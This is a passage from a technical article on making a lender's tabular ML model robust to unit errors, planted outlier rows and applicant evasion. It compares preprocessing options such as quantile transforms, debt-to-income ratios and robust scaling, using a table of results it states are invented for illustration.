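When a comparison between two columns is known to matter, the defender can calculate it from the raw values and rank the result. The lender can add a column for debt divided by income, which makes "debt exceeds income" a single threshold again. If debts and incomes in the example are independent, that threshold, a ratio of 1, lies at the 78th percentile.

Ranking the ratio removes some distortions applied to both the reference and new rows. Multiplying all debts by 1,000 multiplies every ratio by 1,000, so their order doesn't change. Squaring both columns also preserves the order. But taking the logarithm of one or both columns can reorder the ratios, so ranking may not remove that distortion.

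A ratio also gives an applicant's lies more influence. Someone who earns 10,000 and owes 12,000 can report an income of 12,500. The income quantile then rises from 0.08 to 0.14, as it would without the ratio, but the debt-to-income ratio also falls from 1.20 to 0.96 and crosses the lender's threshold. A defender should therefore prefer ratios in which someone has verified at least one of the two numbers. The defender also needs a rule for handling zero incomes before dividing.

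Adding ratios might recover some of the lost accuracy, but how much is uncertain. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* found that adding combinations of columns to raw inputs made no difference to the median classification score of TabPFN-3 or TabICLv2, perhaps because these models can already derive such combinations. Deriving them from ranked inputs might be harder, in which case the added columns would help more.

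For columns in the same unit, the defender can instead pool the incomes and debts into one reference set and rank both columns against it. Debt then has a higher quantile than income whenever it is larger, unless both values fall in the same gap between reference values. Pooling still cancels a distortion that affects both columns equally, such as a change of currency, but it no longer cancels one that affects only debts.

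The table compares the options against four manipulations. "Returns" means that the manipulation can substantially change the model's input again.

| Option | Two-sided change of unit | Two-sided logarithm | One planted outlier | Extreme new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile, uniform output | Cancels | Cancels | Small effect | Capped |
| Robust scaling and smooth clipping | Cancels | Returns | Small effect, except in mostly-zero columns | Capped |
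| Kernel density integral, default width | Cancels | Returns in part | Returns | Capped |
| Quantile and magnitude flag | Cancels | Returns in part | Small effect | Capped, but changes the flag |
| Quantile and ranked ratios | Cancels | Returns through the ratio | Small effect | Capped |

Every option merely caps a one-sided change of unit, and none of them stops an attacker who moves a row within the normal range.

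### A procedure for choosing

The defender can compare the options by running the same model under each of them:

1. Pick two to five options, including ordinary standardisation as a baseline. Use the same training and test rows for all of them. Retrain and retune a network for each option. For a pretrained model, transform the context and query rows and leave the weights alone.
2. Measure accuracy on clean rows collected later than the training rows. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, give a reason for this. On several of their eight large datasets, extra training data improved results on rows like the training rows but worsened them on later or otherwise different rows, if the networks had been chosen using only familiar rows.
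3. Apply a two-sided logarithm or cube root, refit the transform, and measure again. The accuracy of an exact quantile transform should not change.
4. Multiply one important column by 1,000 in the new rows only.
5. Restore the data, add one reference row with a value 1,000 times the column's maximum, and refit.
6. Run the strongest in-range evasion attack available, with the same raw budgets for every option, and record accuracy on the attacked rows.
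7. Multiply each accuracy by the share of predictions likely to face that condition, and add up the results.

The figures below are invented to show how a lender might read such a comparison. They do not come from any experiment.

| Condition (invented results) | Weight | Standardisation | Robust scaling and smooth clipping | Quantile | Quantile and ranked ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 86.0% | 86.4% | 85.2% | 86.1% |
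| Two-sided logarithm | 0.01 | 80.0% | 81.0% | 85.2% | 84.0% |
| One-sided factor of 1,000 | 0.02 | 52.0% | 70.0% | 71.0% | 69.0% |
| One planted outlier | 0.02 | 74.0% | 86.3% | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| In-range evasion | 0.05 | 41.0% | 42.0% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Weighted average | 1.00 | 82.8% | 83.8% | 82.6% | 83.3% |

This lender should choose robust scaling with smooth clipping. The plain quantile transform comes last, slightly behind standardisation, even though it has the best results under both distortions. It scores 1.2 points lower than the recommended method on clean rows, which make up 90% of the total, and its advantage under a two-sided logarithm applies to only 1% of rows.

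The lender should then check how far the weights would have to change to alter the decision. If weight moved from clean rows to two-sided distortions, the quantile transform with ratios would overtake the current choice when those distortions reached a weight of about 0.17, and the plain quantile transform would do so at about 0.36. Few lenders rebuild their tables so carelessly that a third of their predictions use distorted columns, so the choice is fairly safe against the plain quantile transform. Its half-point lead over quantiles with ratios is less secure. Repeating the comparison on several splits would show whether that lead exceeds the random variation.

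The lender can reasonably base the weights of accidental errors on past incidents. If 2% of batches in recent years arrived in the wrong unit, the lender can start with a weight of 0.02 and lower it if an out-of-range alarm stops most of those batches before the model uses them.

Deliberate attacks need different treatment because an attacker picks the weakness that works best for them, so the lender should look at the worst result each kind of attacker could cause. Someone who can add a row to the reference table could cut accuracy under standardisation to 74% at will, which is a good reason to reject standardisation even if it had performed best on average. An applicant who controls only one row would use in-range evasion, where accuracy is between 37% and 42% under every option. Changing the transform does little against this attack, and the lender would do better to verify incomes.
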